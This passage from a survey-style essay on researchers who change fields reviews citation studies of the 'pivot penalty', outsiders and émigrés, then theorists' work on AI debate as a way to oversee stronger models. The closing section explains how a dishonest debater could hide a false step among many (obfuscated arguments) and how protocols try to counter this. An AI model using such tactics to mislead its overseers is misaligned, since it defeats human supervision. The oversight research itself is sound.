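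The median pivot size was 0.60 for 2020 papers unrelated to COVID-19, although most of their authors had not changed fields. A single paper cites only a small selection of the journals its author uses, so even a researcher who stays in one field will usually score well above zero. Only scores near the top of the scale indicate moves like Delbrück's or Abbott's.

### The pivot penalty

Hill and colleagues applied the measure to about 26 million papers published between 1970 and 2015. They called a paper a hit if its citations put it in the top 5% of its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits. The proportion fell steadily as pivots grew, to 2.2% for the largest. They call this decline the pivot penalty.

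Part of the gap could arise because weaker researchers change fields more often, as Le Pair had worried. To account for this, the study also compared papers by the same person. A researcher's smallest pivots were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits than that person's other papers, and the largest were 1.8 points less likely. The gap between the extremes is therefore 3.9 points, compared with 5.2 when papers by different people are pooled. About three quarters of the penalty remains after accounting for differences between people.

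The pattern appeared in 93% of 154 fields, and it had grown steeper over five decades in 88% of them. Hill and colleagues also found it in 1.8 million American patents, where 8.0% of those with the smallest pivots were hits, compared with 3.8% of those with the largest.

Large pivots were even rarer among the top 1% and top 0.1% of papers. This is evidence against the view that large moves are a gamble that usually fails but occasionally succeeds enormously, because large pivots would then be common among the very best papers even if they did badly on average. However, Feng Shi and James Evans, who measured novelty and distance differently, found that surprising work by outsiders was unusually likely to succeed.

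For anyone hoping to recruit senior people, it matters whether the penalty grows with age. Hill and colleagues found it slightly steeper later in a career, but strong even among beginners. Two other studies point the other way. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* reports that a large increase (one standard deviation) in a researcher's specialization went with about 26% more citations per paper. This reward was smaller for more experienced researchers, though specialization never became a disadvantage. Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, found that the most productive scientists switched topics less than others in the first twelve years of their careers and more than others after that. This may be because productive older scientists have the students and money to try several things at once. None of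 these results suggests that age greatly affects how a typical change of direction turns out.

### Retractions and the pandemic

Researchers usually choose when to pivot. Someone whose work is going badly may look for a new subject, and would have published weaker papers anyway. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for events that pushed or pulled people into new areas.

The study used retractions, in which a journal withdraws a paper as unreliable, as the push to change direction. It compared 146,744 researchers who had cited one of 13,456 retracted papers before its retraction, and were not among its authors, with researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. Relative to the comparison group, the first group's average pivot size rose by 0.025 after the retraction, and its hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points. Both changes were larger, at 0.037 and 0.7 percentage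 points, among researchers who had cited the retracted paper more than once.

This is better evidence of causation than the basic comparison, but the effect it implies seems too large. If the extra pivoting caused the whole fall in the hit rate, a move from 0 to 1 on the scale would lower it by 0.4/0.025 = 16 percentage points. The actual gap between the smallest and largest pivots is about 5 points, and the average paper has only a 5% chance of being a hit. Retractions probably harmed these researchers in other ways, for example by discrediting results they had built on.

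COVID-19 pulled many researchers into a new subject. Almost no one was working on coronaviruses before 2020, yet by May of that year 4.5% of all new scientific papers were about the pandemic. Their median pivot size was 0.82. The papers were too recent to judge by their own citations, so Hill and colleagues used the past hit rates of the journals that accepted them. COVID-19 papers appeared in better journals than other papers, as one would expect for such a popular topic. But authors who had moved further from their earlier work did worse than those who had moved less, and for the largest pivots this penalty was greater than the advantage of the topic's popularity.

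The pandemic is in some ways a good comparison for alignment, because it was a new and urgent problem that capable people from every field wanted to help with. But most of them had only months to learn the subject, while Abbott spent a year just being taught.

### Teams, co-authors and grants

A newcomer to a field can look for partners who know it. COVID-19 papers had 1.5 more authors than was usual in their fields, and their authors worked unusually often with people they had never published with. Larger teams and teams with new co-authors did better in general. But large pivots still did worse than small ones within each kind of team, and among papers both with and without a grant. When Hill and colleagues adjusted for all these factors together, along with career stage and productivity, the penalty for large pivots shrank only slightly.

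This is discouraging for people who hope money and collaboration will make a move easy, but it does not test the arrangements that worked best in the historical cases. Two physicists who meet and write a paper about epidemics count as new co-authors, even if neither knows any epidemiology. Eve Marder, by contrast, was useful to Abbott because she knew the field and saw him every day. Grants usually pay for a particular project, and the papers they supported tended to involve small pivots. The Sloan fellowships paid people to spend years learning a new subject, which an ordinary grant rarely does.

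### Unusual combinations and missing foundations

One possible reason for the penalty is that readers in the new field don't know the researcher's name. To test this, Hill and colleagues compared papers that the same person published in the same journal at about the same time, and so for much the same readers. Among these papers, the penalty was about 28% less steep. Reputation therefore seems to explain some of the penalty, but most of it must have another cause.

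The references suggest a possible cause. Researchers can measure how unusual a paper's references are by checking how often other papers cite the same pairs of journals. A paper on heart disease might cite a cardiology journal and an epidemiology journal, which is a common pair. If it also cites a journal on the flow of liquids through pipes, it adds unusual pairs. Earlier work had found that the most influential papers cite mostly common pairs, along with a few unusual ones.

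Papers with large pivots had plenty of unusual combinations, so the newcomers' ideas were new to the field and not only to them. But the papers lacked ordinary combinations, which suggests that the newcomers knew too little of what insiders had already put together. Rashevsky's theory of cell division, which combined diffusion with surface tension but left out the chromosomes, fits this description closely. If this explanation is right, newcomers could address the problem by learning the field's established knowledge, which would not make their new ideas any less new.

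### Objections to the measure

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, had the working paper evaluated before *Nature* published the study. Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that the single evaluator praised the data and the breadth of the findings but thought the benefits of pivoting needed more attention. The evaluator also suggested that the rewards of a pivot might come late, that journals' preferences might have changed over time, and that fields would be a better unit than journals.

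Hill and colleagues partly answer the points about timing and fields. They counted citations over several periods and repeated the analysis with broad fields in place of journals, and the penalty appeared each time. But longer periods do not help much if a new subject takes decades to attract readers. The 1935 paper on the gene, for example, did not become widely known until Schrödinger's book came out nine years later.

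Citations are also a poor guide to whether a claim is right. Barabási and Albert's paper on scale-free networks has been very heavily cited, although its main claim about real networks has not held up. A careful paper that told physicists to read Herbert Simon first would have been cited far less. Hill and colleagues also looked beyond academic readers. Later patents were 43% less likely to cite papers with the largest pivots than papers with the smallest, and the stock market valued patents with the largest pivots 29% lower. These results make it harder to blame the penalty on academic snobbery, but they are weak evidence about theoretical work, which may take a long time to lead to a product.

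### Moving at the start of a career

If researchers who change fields lose out because they leave behind expertise and a reputation, people who have neither should lose almost nothing by changing. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, using 171,347 applications to PhD programs at a large American public university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their last degree. The researchers measured the distance between subjects by comparing the words used in the abstracts of each subject's papers. Computer hardware is 0.07 from theoretical computer science, physics is 0.32 from astronomy, and psychology is 0.64 from neuroscience. The average distance for applicants changing subject was 0.305, about as far as physics is from astronomy.

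Applicants who changed subject had slightly lower undergraduate grades. After adjusting for grades, test scores and other differences, the average change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.80 percentage points, from a base of 15.0%. This was the same effect as a 0.06-point drop in grade average on a four-point scale. The penalty appeared to be about three quarters smaller when a professor in the new field had written one of the recommendation letters. This difference was statistically significant for two of the three measures of distance between subjects, but not for the main one.

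Among students who enrolled, those who had changed subject by an average amount graduated at a 10.7% lower rate at any given time than comparable students who had stayed in their subject. They published about as many papers, with about as many citations, and were no more likely to be among the most successful in their year. The comparison of papers is fairly rough, because Xiang and colleagues matched students to a publication database by name and counted the 28% they could not find as having published nothing.

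So even beginners do somewhat worse when they change subjects, which means that a lost reputation cannot be the whole explanation. But the disadvantage is modest, and it is hard to detect by the time these students publish. This fits the historical cases, in which many of the people who successfully changed fields were young. The evidence is weaker for a student who leaves pure mathematics for a subject much less related to it than astronomy is to physics. The university also admitted only the applicants it thought most likely to succeed, so the students who enrolled probably did better than the rejected ones would have.

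### When staying put becomes costly

Staying in an old field is sometimes risky, which none of these comparisons takes into account. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat other methods of recognizing images by a wide margin, and within a few years deep learning, the use of networks with many layers, had displaced much of the older statistical work in machine learning.

*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at either of the two leading machine learning conferences in the decade before 2013. On average, they had been publishing for more than ten years when the change came. For each later year, a language model scored from 0 to 100 how closely a researcher's new papers resembled their earlier ones, a measure the paper calls persistence.

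Before 2013, persistence with old subjects had no clear connection with citations. Afterwards, when a researcher's persistence score was 20 points higher in one year than in another, their papers from that year ranked about 4 percentile points lower by citations on average. The same 20-point difference went with about 0.6 more papers a year at the two conferences. Researchers who had already been successful, or who belonged to established teams, were slower to change.

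The effect on citations is small compared with everything else that affects a paper's popularity. After Bao and colleagues accounted for stable differences between researchers and between years, persistence and the characteristics of a researcher's co-authors together explained only about 3% of the remaining variation in impact. The main analysis also covers only about half of the 5,359 researchers, because the others did not publish at these conferences often enough.

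This result is compatible with the pivot penalty, although it looks like the reverse. The machine learning researchers who took up deep learning made a fairly short move, keeping their colleagues, conferences and much of their mathematics, and the area they entered was growing very fast. Abbott made a longer move out of particle physics for a similar reason. A senior researcher deciding whether to leave should compare the new field with what the old one will probably be like in ten years, which may be quite different from what it is now.

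### Ten years in a new field

None of these studies follows someone who moves into a field that barely exists and stays for ten years. Le Pair's records show where people ended up but not when they moved. Qi and colleagues include anyone with even one paper outside physics, and Xiang and colleagues follow students only from their applications into their early careers. The researchers in the deep learning study stayed at the same conferences.

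Another limitation of pivot size is that it shrinks within a few years of a move, even if the researcher stays in the new field. Suppose a physicist who has cited only a physics journal moves to neuroscience, cites only a neuroscience journal from then on, and makes the same number of references every year. The first paper has a pivot size of 1. A year later, two thirds of the references from the previous three years are still to physics, and a new paper has a pivot size of 1 − 1/√5 = 0.55. After two years it is 1 − 2/√5 = 0.11, and after three it is 0. The physicist's best work could easily come in year eight, and it would then count as a success for people who stay in their own field. The penalty therefore describes newcomers' early papers much better than their later work in the new field.

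Hill and colleagues also calculated pivot size from all of an author's earlier work and reached similar conclusions. If the same migrant had spent fifteen years in physics, they would still score 0.80 after three years in neuroscience. Because this version keeps counting work in the old field, it gives a high score both to a visitor's only paper in the new field and to one from a migrant's third year there, so it cannot show whether staying helps. Hill and colleagues leave open whether a researcher should give up after a failed pivot or "stick to the new path".

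Hit rates are also harder to interpret in a young science. A hit is a paper with more citations than most others in its field and year, but a database may have no category for a new field. Delbrück's first phage papers would have been compared with papers in medical bacteriology, whose readers had little use for his work. Alignment papers are now compared with those in the rest of computer science.

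To measure what happens to long-term migrants, researchers would have to list everyone who tried to enter a young field, including those who soon left, and follow them for at least a decade. The Alignment Project's successful and unsuccessful applications are the start of such a list.

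## What newcomers do for the fields they enter

A researcher may do worse by changing fields and still help the new field. Suppose 100 physicists move into a young science. Ninety-five of them write papers that hardly anyone reads, and five introduce a method that the whole field uses ten years later. The average physicist would have done better in physics, but the new field has gained a great deal. The pivot penalty measures what happens to authors and their papers, so it cannot show whether a field benefits in this way. Other studies have looked at the fields themselves.

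### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, the economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this idea in the life sciences. They started with 12,935 elite researchers, chosen for achievements such as large grants, highly cited papers and membership in national academies. Of these "stars", 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. An early death usually has nothing to do with the state of the star's field, so the changes that follow are good evidence of the star's effect on it.

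The economists defined a star's field using every paper on which the star was last author in the five years before death. In the life sciences, the last author is normally the head of the laboratory. For each of these papers, the economists used PubMed, the American government's index of biomedical papers, to find the papers most similar to it in keywords, title and abstract, and treated each collection as a subfield. The yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, was last author on 12 papers in that period and therefore had 12 subfields. One of them, built around a 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores, contained 72 related articles.

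Subfields grow and decline whether or not anyone dies, so the economists also needed a comparison. They matched each dead star's paper with others from the same journal and year that had similar numbers of authors and citations. The last author of each matched paper was a living star of about the same age. Herskowitz's yeast paper had ten matches, including one on the hepatitis C virus. The economists compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 that had not. If the number of papers fell by 2% in the subfields that had lost a star and by 10% in the comparison subfields, the estimated effect of the death would be 0.98/0.90 − 1, a rise of about 9%.

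After a star died, papers by their former co-authors fell by 20.7%, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers beforehand, so the total rose by about 5%, which could be chance. The rise in papers by non-collaborators is much harder to attribute to chance. It began only after the death and grew from year to year.

Azoulay and colleagues expected the star's rivals to take over. Instead, most of the additional papers came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield, though few of them were beginners. The increase was also largest among the papers that other scientists went on to cite most:

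| Citation rank among biomedical papers of the same year | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero. The other three suggest that the newcomers brought something the subfields had lacked. They worked on central questions, but drew on newer research and on research from outside the subfields. The number of papers that cited nothing from the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number that cited at least some of it did not rise.

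This is compatible with the advice that newcomers should learn a field's established knowledge first. The average subfield contained only about 76 papers when the star died, so a biologist could know the surrounding field thoroughly and still cite none of them. The "outsiders" in this study were mostly biomedical scientists who had been working on other topics, so their success is weak evidence of how a particle physicist would do in neuroscience.

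### What had kept the outsiders away

Few of the stars themselves controlled grants or journals, which they could have used to keep outsiders out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and only three edited journals.

Outsiders seem mostly to have chosen to stay out of a star scientist's field while the star was alive. They may reasonably have preferred not to challenge a leading authority with a new idea. After the death of a star with more citations than the median, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13%, compared with about 4% after the death of a less cited star.

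Some subfields stayed fairly closed after the star died. Among the more eminent stars, the number of papers by non-collaborators rose by about 22% in subfields with loosely related papers and by about 7% in tightly focused ones. It rose by about 14% where few or none of the star's co-authors had recently sat on NIH panels, and did not rise where more of them had. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result, because several of the differences could be chance and tightly focused subfields may differ from loose ones in other ways.

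Early in their careers, people face barriers too: PhD applicants who change subject are less likely to be admitted. Xiang and colleagues argue that this also limits the new ideas entering a discipline. But the applicants who got in did not stand out later, so it is hard to know how many good ideas are lost this way.

Azoulay and colleagues found that the people who entered a dead star's subfield did not publish more papers in total. The papers they wrote there apparently replaced papers they would otherwise have written on other subjects. In an earlier working paper, Azoulay and colleagues reported the same 8.6% rise and concluded that stars tend to keep their position "a bit too long". They are more cautious in the published version, where they point out that gatekeeping may even help a field in its early days, when people need shared assumptions and methods to build on one another's work.

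Delbrück's phage treaty is a good example of gatekeeping. It made results comparable but steered the group away from dormant phages. A young science may need someone with Delbrück's influence for five years, but it may suffer if the same person still has that influence after twenty.

### Papers for a distant audience

Shi and Evans studied individual papers instead of subfields in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (2023). They used about 20 million biomedical papers and 540,000 physics papers to work out which journals belong together. They then examined roughly 10 million of the biomedical papers and 150,000 of the physics papers, choosing only those published by 2000 so that all had had time to collect citations.

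Their method gives each journal a list of numbers that add up to 1, showing how much of the journal belongs to each of a set of research areas. A computer infers the areas from the journals that papers cite together. The expedition novelty of a paper measures how far its authors' backgrounds lie from the audience of the journal that published it:

expedition novelty = average of (1 − θᵢ · θᵥ)

Here θᵥ is the list for the journal that published the paper, and θᵢ is the list for a journal in which one of the authors has published. The product θᵢ · θᵥ multiplies the two journals' shares in each area and adds the results. The average covers all the journals in which the authors have published.

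Suppose there are only two areas, physics and biology. A physics journal has shares of 0.9 in physics and 0.1 in biology, and a biology journal has the reverse. If someone who has published only in the physics journal publishes there again, the product is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the expedition novelty is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. If they publish in the biology journal instead, the product is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the expedition novelty is 0.82.

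Shi and Evans counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 10% most cited of its year. About 35% of the biomedical papers with the highest expedition novelty were hits, 3.5 times the rate for a random paper. The 2019 preprint, *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise*, gives the same figure. The pattern was even stronger in physics but absent in patents, perhaps because inventors face no referees who defend a discipline's boundaries.

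Shi and Evans also scored each author's career and each team by how unusual a mix of journals they had published in. Hits became more common as these scores rose, but much more gradually. Having both a physicist and a biologist on a team therefore seems to matter less than reaching people who are not used to seeing such work.

Prizes follow a different pattern from citations. Papers that won Nobel Prizes combined subjects in very surprising ways, but they cited a more ordinary mix of journals than the average paper. Shi and Evans suggest that the patterns differ because anyone can cite a paper, while prizes come from committees that represent a discipline and tend to undervalue work that crosses its borders. A newcomer's work may be widely useful long before the field's leading society recognizes it.

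### Expeditions and the pivot penalty

Papers for distant audiences do very well, while papers with large pivots do very badly. This seems odd, but the two studies measure distance differently. Pivot size compares what an author cites now with what they cited before. Expedition novelty compares where an author has published with where the new paper appears. A paper can therefore score low on one measure and very high on the other.

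Take a researcher who has published only in the physics journal, and whose recent papers cited that journal 30 times and a statistics journal 40 times. The researcher applies a familiar method to a problem about proteins and publishes the result in the biology journal. The new paper cites the physics journal 3 times, the statistics journal 4 times and the biology journal twice. Its pivot size is

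1 − (30 × 3 + 40 × 4)/(50 × √29) = 0.07

which is very small. Its expedition novelty is 0.82, as before. Now suppose the same person reads nothing but epidemiology for a month and writes a paper about epidemics for the physics journal. The pivot size is 1, and the expedition novelty is only 0.18.

Newcomers seem to do best when they bring tools they have already mastered to people who need them, and worst when they don't use their expertise. Luria and Delbrück's fluctuation test is an example of the first. Delbrück contributed mathematics that came easily to a physicist, and the paper appeared in *Genetics*, whose readers cared about mutation. Rashevsky also used mathematics he knew well, but he published much of his work in a journal he had founded, where few biologists saw it.

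This explanation is only an inference, because neither study applied both measures to the same papers. Several other differences between the studies could explain the contrast.

One of the journal's anonymous referees wrote in the *Peer Review File* that many surprising combinations are "crackpot ideas" that never get past peer review, so the few that do are likely to be good. Suppose journals accept 10 of every 100 papers from distant authors and 50 of every 100 ordinary ones. If 35% of the accepted papers from distant authors and 10% of the accepted ordinary ones become hits, every 100 attempts would produce 3.5 hits for distant authors and 5 for ordinary ones. Expeditions would then have a much higher hit rate among published papers, but anyone thinking of starting one would be less likely to produce a hit than with an ordinary paper.

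Shi and Evans acknowledge that they could not study rejected papers. But Hill and colleagues also used published papers to measure the pivot penalty, so peer review can explain the contrast only if reviewers are harder on authors from distant fields than on authors who have changed what they read. That is plausible, since a physicist who takes up epidemiology can still send the paper to a physics journal.

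The studies also define success differently. Hill and colleagues compared each paper with others in its own field, while Shi and Evans compared it with all the papers in their biomedical or physics collection from the same year. Papers on molecular biology usually get more citations than papers on nursing, so a nurse who publishes in a molecular biology journal is more likely to have a hit by Shi and Evans's definition, even if the paper is only average for that journal.

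General journals such as *Nature* and *Science* may cause a further problem. Suppose there are ten areas and a general journal has a share of 0.1 in each. The product θᵢ · θᵥ is then 0.1 whatever the other journal is, so every paper in the general journal has an expedition novelty of 0.9, even if its authors have never published anywhere else. Papers in such journals also attract far more citations than most. If Shi and Evans's method spreads general journals across areas in this way, part of the 3.5-fold advantage comes from publishing in a famous journal.

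Shi and Evans also did not compare papers by the same person, whereas Hill and colleagues did. Scientists who get published in a distant field's journals may be more able or better known than average, in which case they would have had more hits wherever they published. In the preprint, Shi and Evans wrote that seeking out the problems of distant audiences, "if successful", dramatically increases the likelihood of disrupting scientific attention. In the published paper, they call for experiments to find out whether expeditions cause advances at all.

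The difference between old tools and new audiences probably explains some of the contrast, because it also fits the historical cases. The 3.5-fold figure is still a poor guide to the results of a typical expedition.

### Are marginal people more inventive?

Sociologists were arguing about outsiders long before anyone could calculate such scores. Many thought that people at the edge of a profession should be more inventive because they have fewer habits and less to lose. The idea is hard to test because someone can count as marginal for being young, new to the subject, trained in another discipline or employed outside a university, and most innovators will fit at least one of these descriptions.

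In 1983 Thomas Gieryn and Richard Hirsh tested the idea that marginal scientists are more likely to innovate. They studied X-ray astronomy and found no consistent link between marginality and innovation. The field began to grow quickly in 1962, when Riccardo Giacconi and his colleagues used a rocket to find the first X-ray source beyond the solar system. Giacconi was a cosmic-ray physicist working for a private company, which fits the idea. But nearly everyone in such a new field had come from somewhere else, so Gieryn and Hirsh compared its innovators with its other researchers.

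The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton replied in 1984 that the effect was more substantial than they had allowed. Even if he was right, the effect was probably not very large, since researchers could disagree about whether it was visible at all. The same caution applies to alignment, where most researchers also trained in another field. A leading figure's background in physics or philosophy proves nothing unless the less successful researchers had different backgrounds.

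Experiments can avoid this problem by giving insiders and outsiders the same task. *Adapting to LLMs* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which Franke and colleagues asked carpenters, roofers and inline skaters to improve safety equipment for their own activity and for the other two. Each group had more novel ideas for the others' equipment than for its own. Franke and colleagues also found that the outsiders' ideas were less ready for immediate use.

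In 2010, Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani published a study of 166 scientific problems that companies had posted on InnoCentive, a website where anyone could propose a solution and the best one won a cash prize. More than 12,000 scientists took part, and the judges did not know who had submitted each solution. The further a scientist's field was from the field of the problem, the more likely that scientist was to win. Women also did better than men, which Jeppesen and Lakhani saw as further evidence that marginality helps, because women had often been kept out of the inner circles of science.

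The result is impressive, partly because the judges could not be swayed by anyone's reputation. But the companies had already done much of the work by noticing the problem, deciding that it was worth money, removing whatever an outsider would not understand, and writing down what would count as a solution. A company might ask for a way to keep a certain compound stable at 40°C for six months. Scientists from distant fields could enter if they recognized the problem and ignore it if they didn't, so those who entered were not a random sample of scientists from distant fields.

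In Duede and Evans's terms, the insiders had already found the anomaly and needed only someone who knew a pattern that would resolve it. Young sciences have few problems like this. Levine's open problems for mathematicians are an attempt to supply some for alignment. The InnoCentive results are a good reason to think outsiders could solve them, but much weaker evidence that outsiders can decide which problems alignment researchers should work on.

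### When many newcomers arrive at once

Most of these studies concern newcomers who arrive one or two at a time. Political upheavals have sometimes sent many scientists to a new country together, and economists have used two of these episodes to measure the effect on the people already there.

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists from German universities, and some chemists went to the United States. Kasimir Fajans, who had helped propose the theory of isotopes, left Munich for the University of Michigan. In 2014 Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger compared American patents in the émigrés' areas of chemistry with those in the areas of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' areas.

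The émigrés might have chosen to come because their areas were already growing in America. To check, the economists looked at the areas of all the chemists the Nazis had dismissed, wherever they ended up, since the Nazis had not considered American industry when deciding whom to dismiss. The economists still found a substantial increase. Most of it came from American inventors who were new to these areas. Those already working in them did not become much more productive, so the émigrés' main effect was to attract other people.

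George Borjas and Kirk Doran found quite different effects in mathematics. Soviet mathematicians had worked largely apart from the West for decades and had different strengths. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than a thousand of them emigrated, many to the United States. In a 2012 study, Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians whose work overlapped with the Soviets' specialties to those whose work did not. The first group became less productive, wrote fewer outstanding papers, and more often moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The Soviets' papers made up for the loss but did not noticeably increase the total. In a later study of "cognitive mobility", Borjas and Doran found that American mathematicians tended to move away from the areas the Soviets had entered, the reverse of what had happened in chemistry.

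The number of places available probably explains much of the difference. American companies could hire more chemists whenever chemistry was profitable, and there is no limit on the number of patents. Mathematicians compete for professorships and for space in leading journals, and neither grew fast enough to absorb the new arrivals. Counting papers also misses some of what American mathematicians gained. Someone who lost a job to a Soviet rival may have learned a powerful technique from that rival's work, as may hundreds of others.

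Both groups stayed in their own disciplines, so these studies show more about competition than about the value of an outsider's point of view. They still matter for a young science that recruits from other fields. Its existing researchers may gain colleagues and students, as in chemistry, if money and jobs grow with the number of newcomers. But if the budget is fixed, famous recruits may take grants and jobs from less famous people who have spent years learning the subject.

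### Outsiders in research on language models

Large language models have recently drawn researchers from many disciplines towards AI. Xu and colleagues studied 7,106 people who had published on these models. They classed those who helped develop the models as insiders and those who used them in a field such as medicine, biology or psychology as outsiders. They then used a language model to classify the abstracts of papers each person wrote before and after taking up the subject, and checked the results against publication records.

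The outsiders' work became more focused on applications, crossed more disciplinary boundaries and paid more attention to social responsibility. The insiders began to work with a wider range of institutions. The first result is partly built into the definitions, since people the study calls outsiders because they apply language models will naturally write about applications. Xu and colleagues think the insiders changed in response to the outsiders. They may be right, but companies and hospitals were also becoming interested in AI then and would have approached the insiders anyway.

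Most of these outsiders have not changed fields. A doctor who uses a language model to summarize patients' records is still doing medicine. Their citation records are also hard to compare with those of earlier newcomers, because AI itself attracts readers. Xu and colleagues describe a study of 87.6 million papers in which Gao and Wang found that papers using AI were more likely to be cited both inside and outside their own fields.

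A smaller group of outsiders studies the models themselves, and this work is closer to alignment. Hagendorff and colleagues have proposed a "machine psychology" that would examine how far language models share human biases and ways of reasoning. Almeida and colleagues gave models classic psychological tests on subjects such as deception and hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one could have predicted it.

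These psychologists are bringing methods they know well to a new subject, as the most successful newcomers seem to have done. But the methods rest on assumptions about people, such as that participants haven't heard of the experiment. That is usually true of people who take part in an experiment on hindsight bias, but a language model's training data probably include descriptions of the same experiment. To find out whether a result reflects the model's reasoning or its training data, the psychologists will need to work with people who know how the model was built.

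## What theorists who moved into alignment have produced

Theorists have worked on alignment for more than a decade, so there are already results to judge. Most came from theoretical computer science and mathematics, and a few from physics. In their best work, they specify exactly what a method could achieve under explicit assumptions. They have had more trouble showing that real AI systems and their human supervisors satisfy those assumptions.

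### Debate, an idea from complexity theory

Developers train language models partly by having people or other models rate their answers, which works only while the rater can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed helping the rater by having two AI systems, each trained to win, argue for different answers in front of a weaker judge. If one system makes a false claim, the other has an incentive to expose it. The proposal depends on their stated assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

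None of the three was a senior complexity theorist. Paul Christiano had studied quantum computing under Scott Aaronson at MIT, Dario Amodei had a doctorate in physics, and Geoffrey Irving had come to OpenAI from Google's AI laboratory.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are really 168. She must also say how many lie below 500 and how many above. If her two numbers add up to 170, at least one of them is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then gives counts for each half of that range, and they continue. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. A range of a million numbers takes 20 rounds.

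Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who sees only one AI's answer can handle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. A judge who hears a long debate between perfect players can handle PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns, and theorists believe it is far larger than NP.

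The proof of this in the 2018 paper is only two sentences long because it relies on a textbook theorem. Complexity theorists had studied contests of this kind since 1981. Irving and colleagues added the suggestion that such a contest could train an AI, and they called the connection an analogy. They also ran a small test in which a program had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them.

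Debate changed which problems alignment researchers worked on. The question of how to supervise something smarter than us is hard to start on, and debate gave theorists a version they could work with: what can a weak judge verify with the help of two strong players, one of whom may be lying?

### What the later theorems assume

The 2018 theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. With real systems, the honest debater might lose because refuting a lie takes too long. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates in which the honest debater can beat an opponent with unlimited computing power using a realistic amount of computation. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgments, however long the task. For instance, a person would check a long legal contract by reading a few sentences. The three researchers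 also wrote one of their main theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

The guarantee holds only if the debaters write out their whole argument in steps that people could check if they had the time. Many correct answers from an AI may not come with such an argument.

These theorems use two debaters because one is not enough in general. In the most famous results of this kind, a single untrusted prover convinces a weak verifier, but the proofs require a mathematical description of everything being computed. If some steps require asking a person for a judgment, no such description exists, so the results fail. A second debater who wants to expose the first makes up for the missing description.

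Debaters could save effort by splitting a question into parts and arguing only about the part in dispute, as with the primes. This leads to what alignment researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice supports a false claim with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. Bob knows there is a mistake but has to guess which step it is in, so he has a one in a hundred chance of being right. Researchers had already seen this problem in experiments with debate.

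*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's role so that he gives each step a probability. Alice then has to pick a step and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. Bob can rate all 100 steps at 99%, which implies that about one of them is false. One false step is enough to invalidate an argument that needs them all, and Alice cannot show that any particular estimate is wrong.

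The same tactic can defeat a true argument. If all 100 steps are correct, an estimate of 99% for each is only slightly too low, so Alice gains little by challenging any one of them. The theorem therefore guarantees an honest Alice victory only if she has a stable argument, one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its steps. An argument that rests on 100 independent witnesses is stable if most of them would have to be wrong for it to fail. An honest Bob can defeat false arguments whether or not they are stable, so when the method errs, it tends to reject good answers.

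The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. Three complexity theorists from Berkeley and Austin found the error, repaired it, and became co-authors. Navaie had found that none of ten alignment papers included an independent check of its central claim, so this correction is a clear case of newcomers raising the standard of rigor.

Established theorists have also started to contribute. Mario Szegedy, who has twice won the Gödel Prize, the main award in theoretical computer science, co-wrote *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026). The paper asks how little of a debate the judge has to read. In the debate, Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. If there are about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob chose,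 since 2²⁰ is about a million, and 3 more to check it, for a total of 23.

The paper also shows that proving slightly stronger lower limits on this number would solve a long-standing open problem in circuit complexity. That makes the subject attractive to complexity theorists, but it may also pull them towards questions that matter more to their old field. A human judge usually struggles to decide whether a single claim is true, and counting the bits does not make that easier.

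The cryptographer Yael Kalai and two colleagues at MIT doubt that real debates would meet the theorems' conditions, which require the two systems to be equally capable and one of them to have a reason to tell the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), they return to a single prover and look for cases in which that is enough. An example is a task whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the human judgments behind it are wrong, so the judge can rely on spot checks. If changing the result takes errors in at least 1% of the judgments, 300 random checks will find at least one of those errors about 95% of the time. Their full method must also handle a dishonest prover that lies about which questions it was supposed to ask.

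### Debate in experiments

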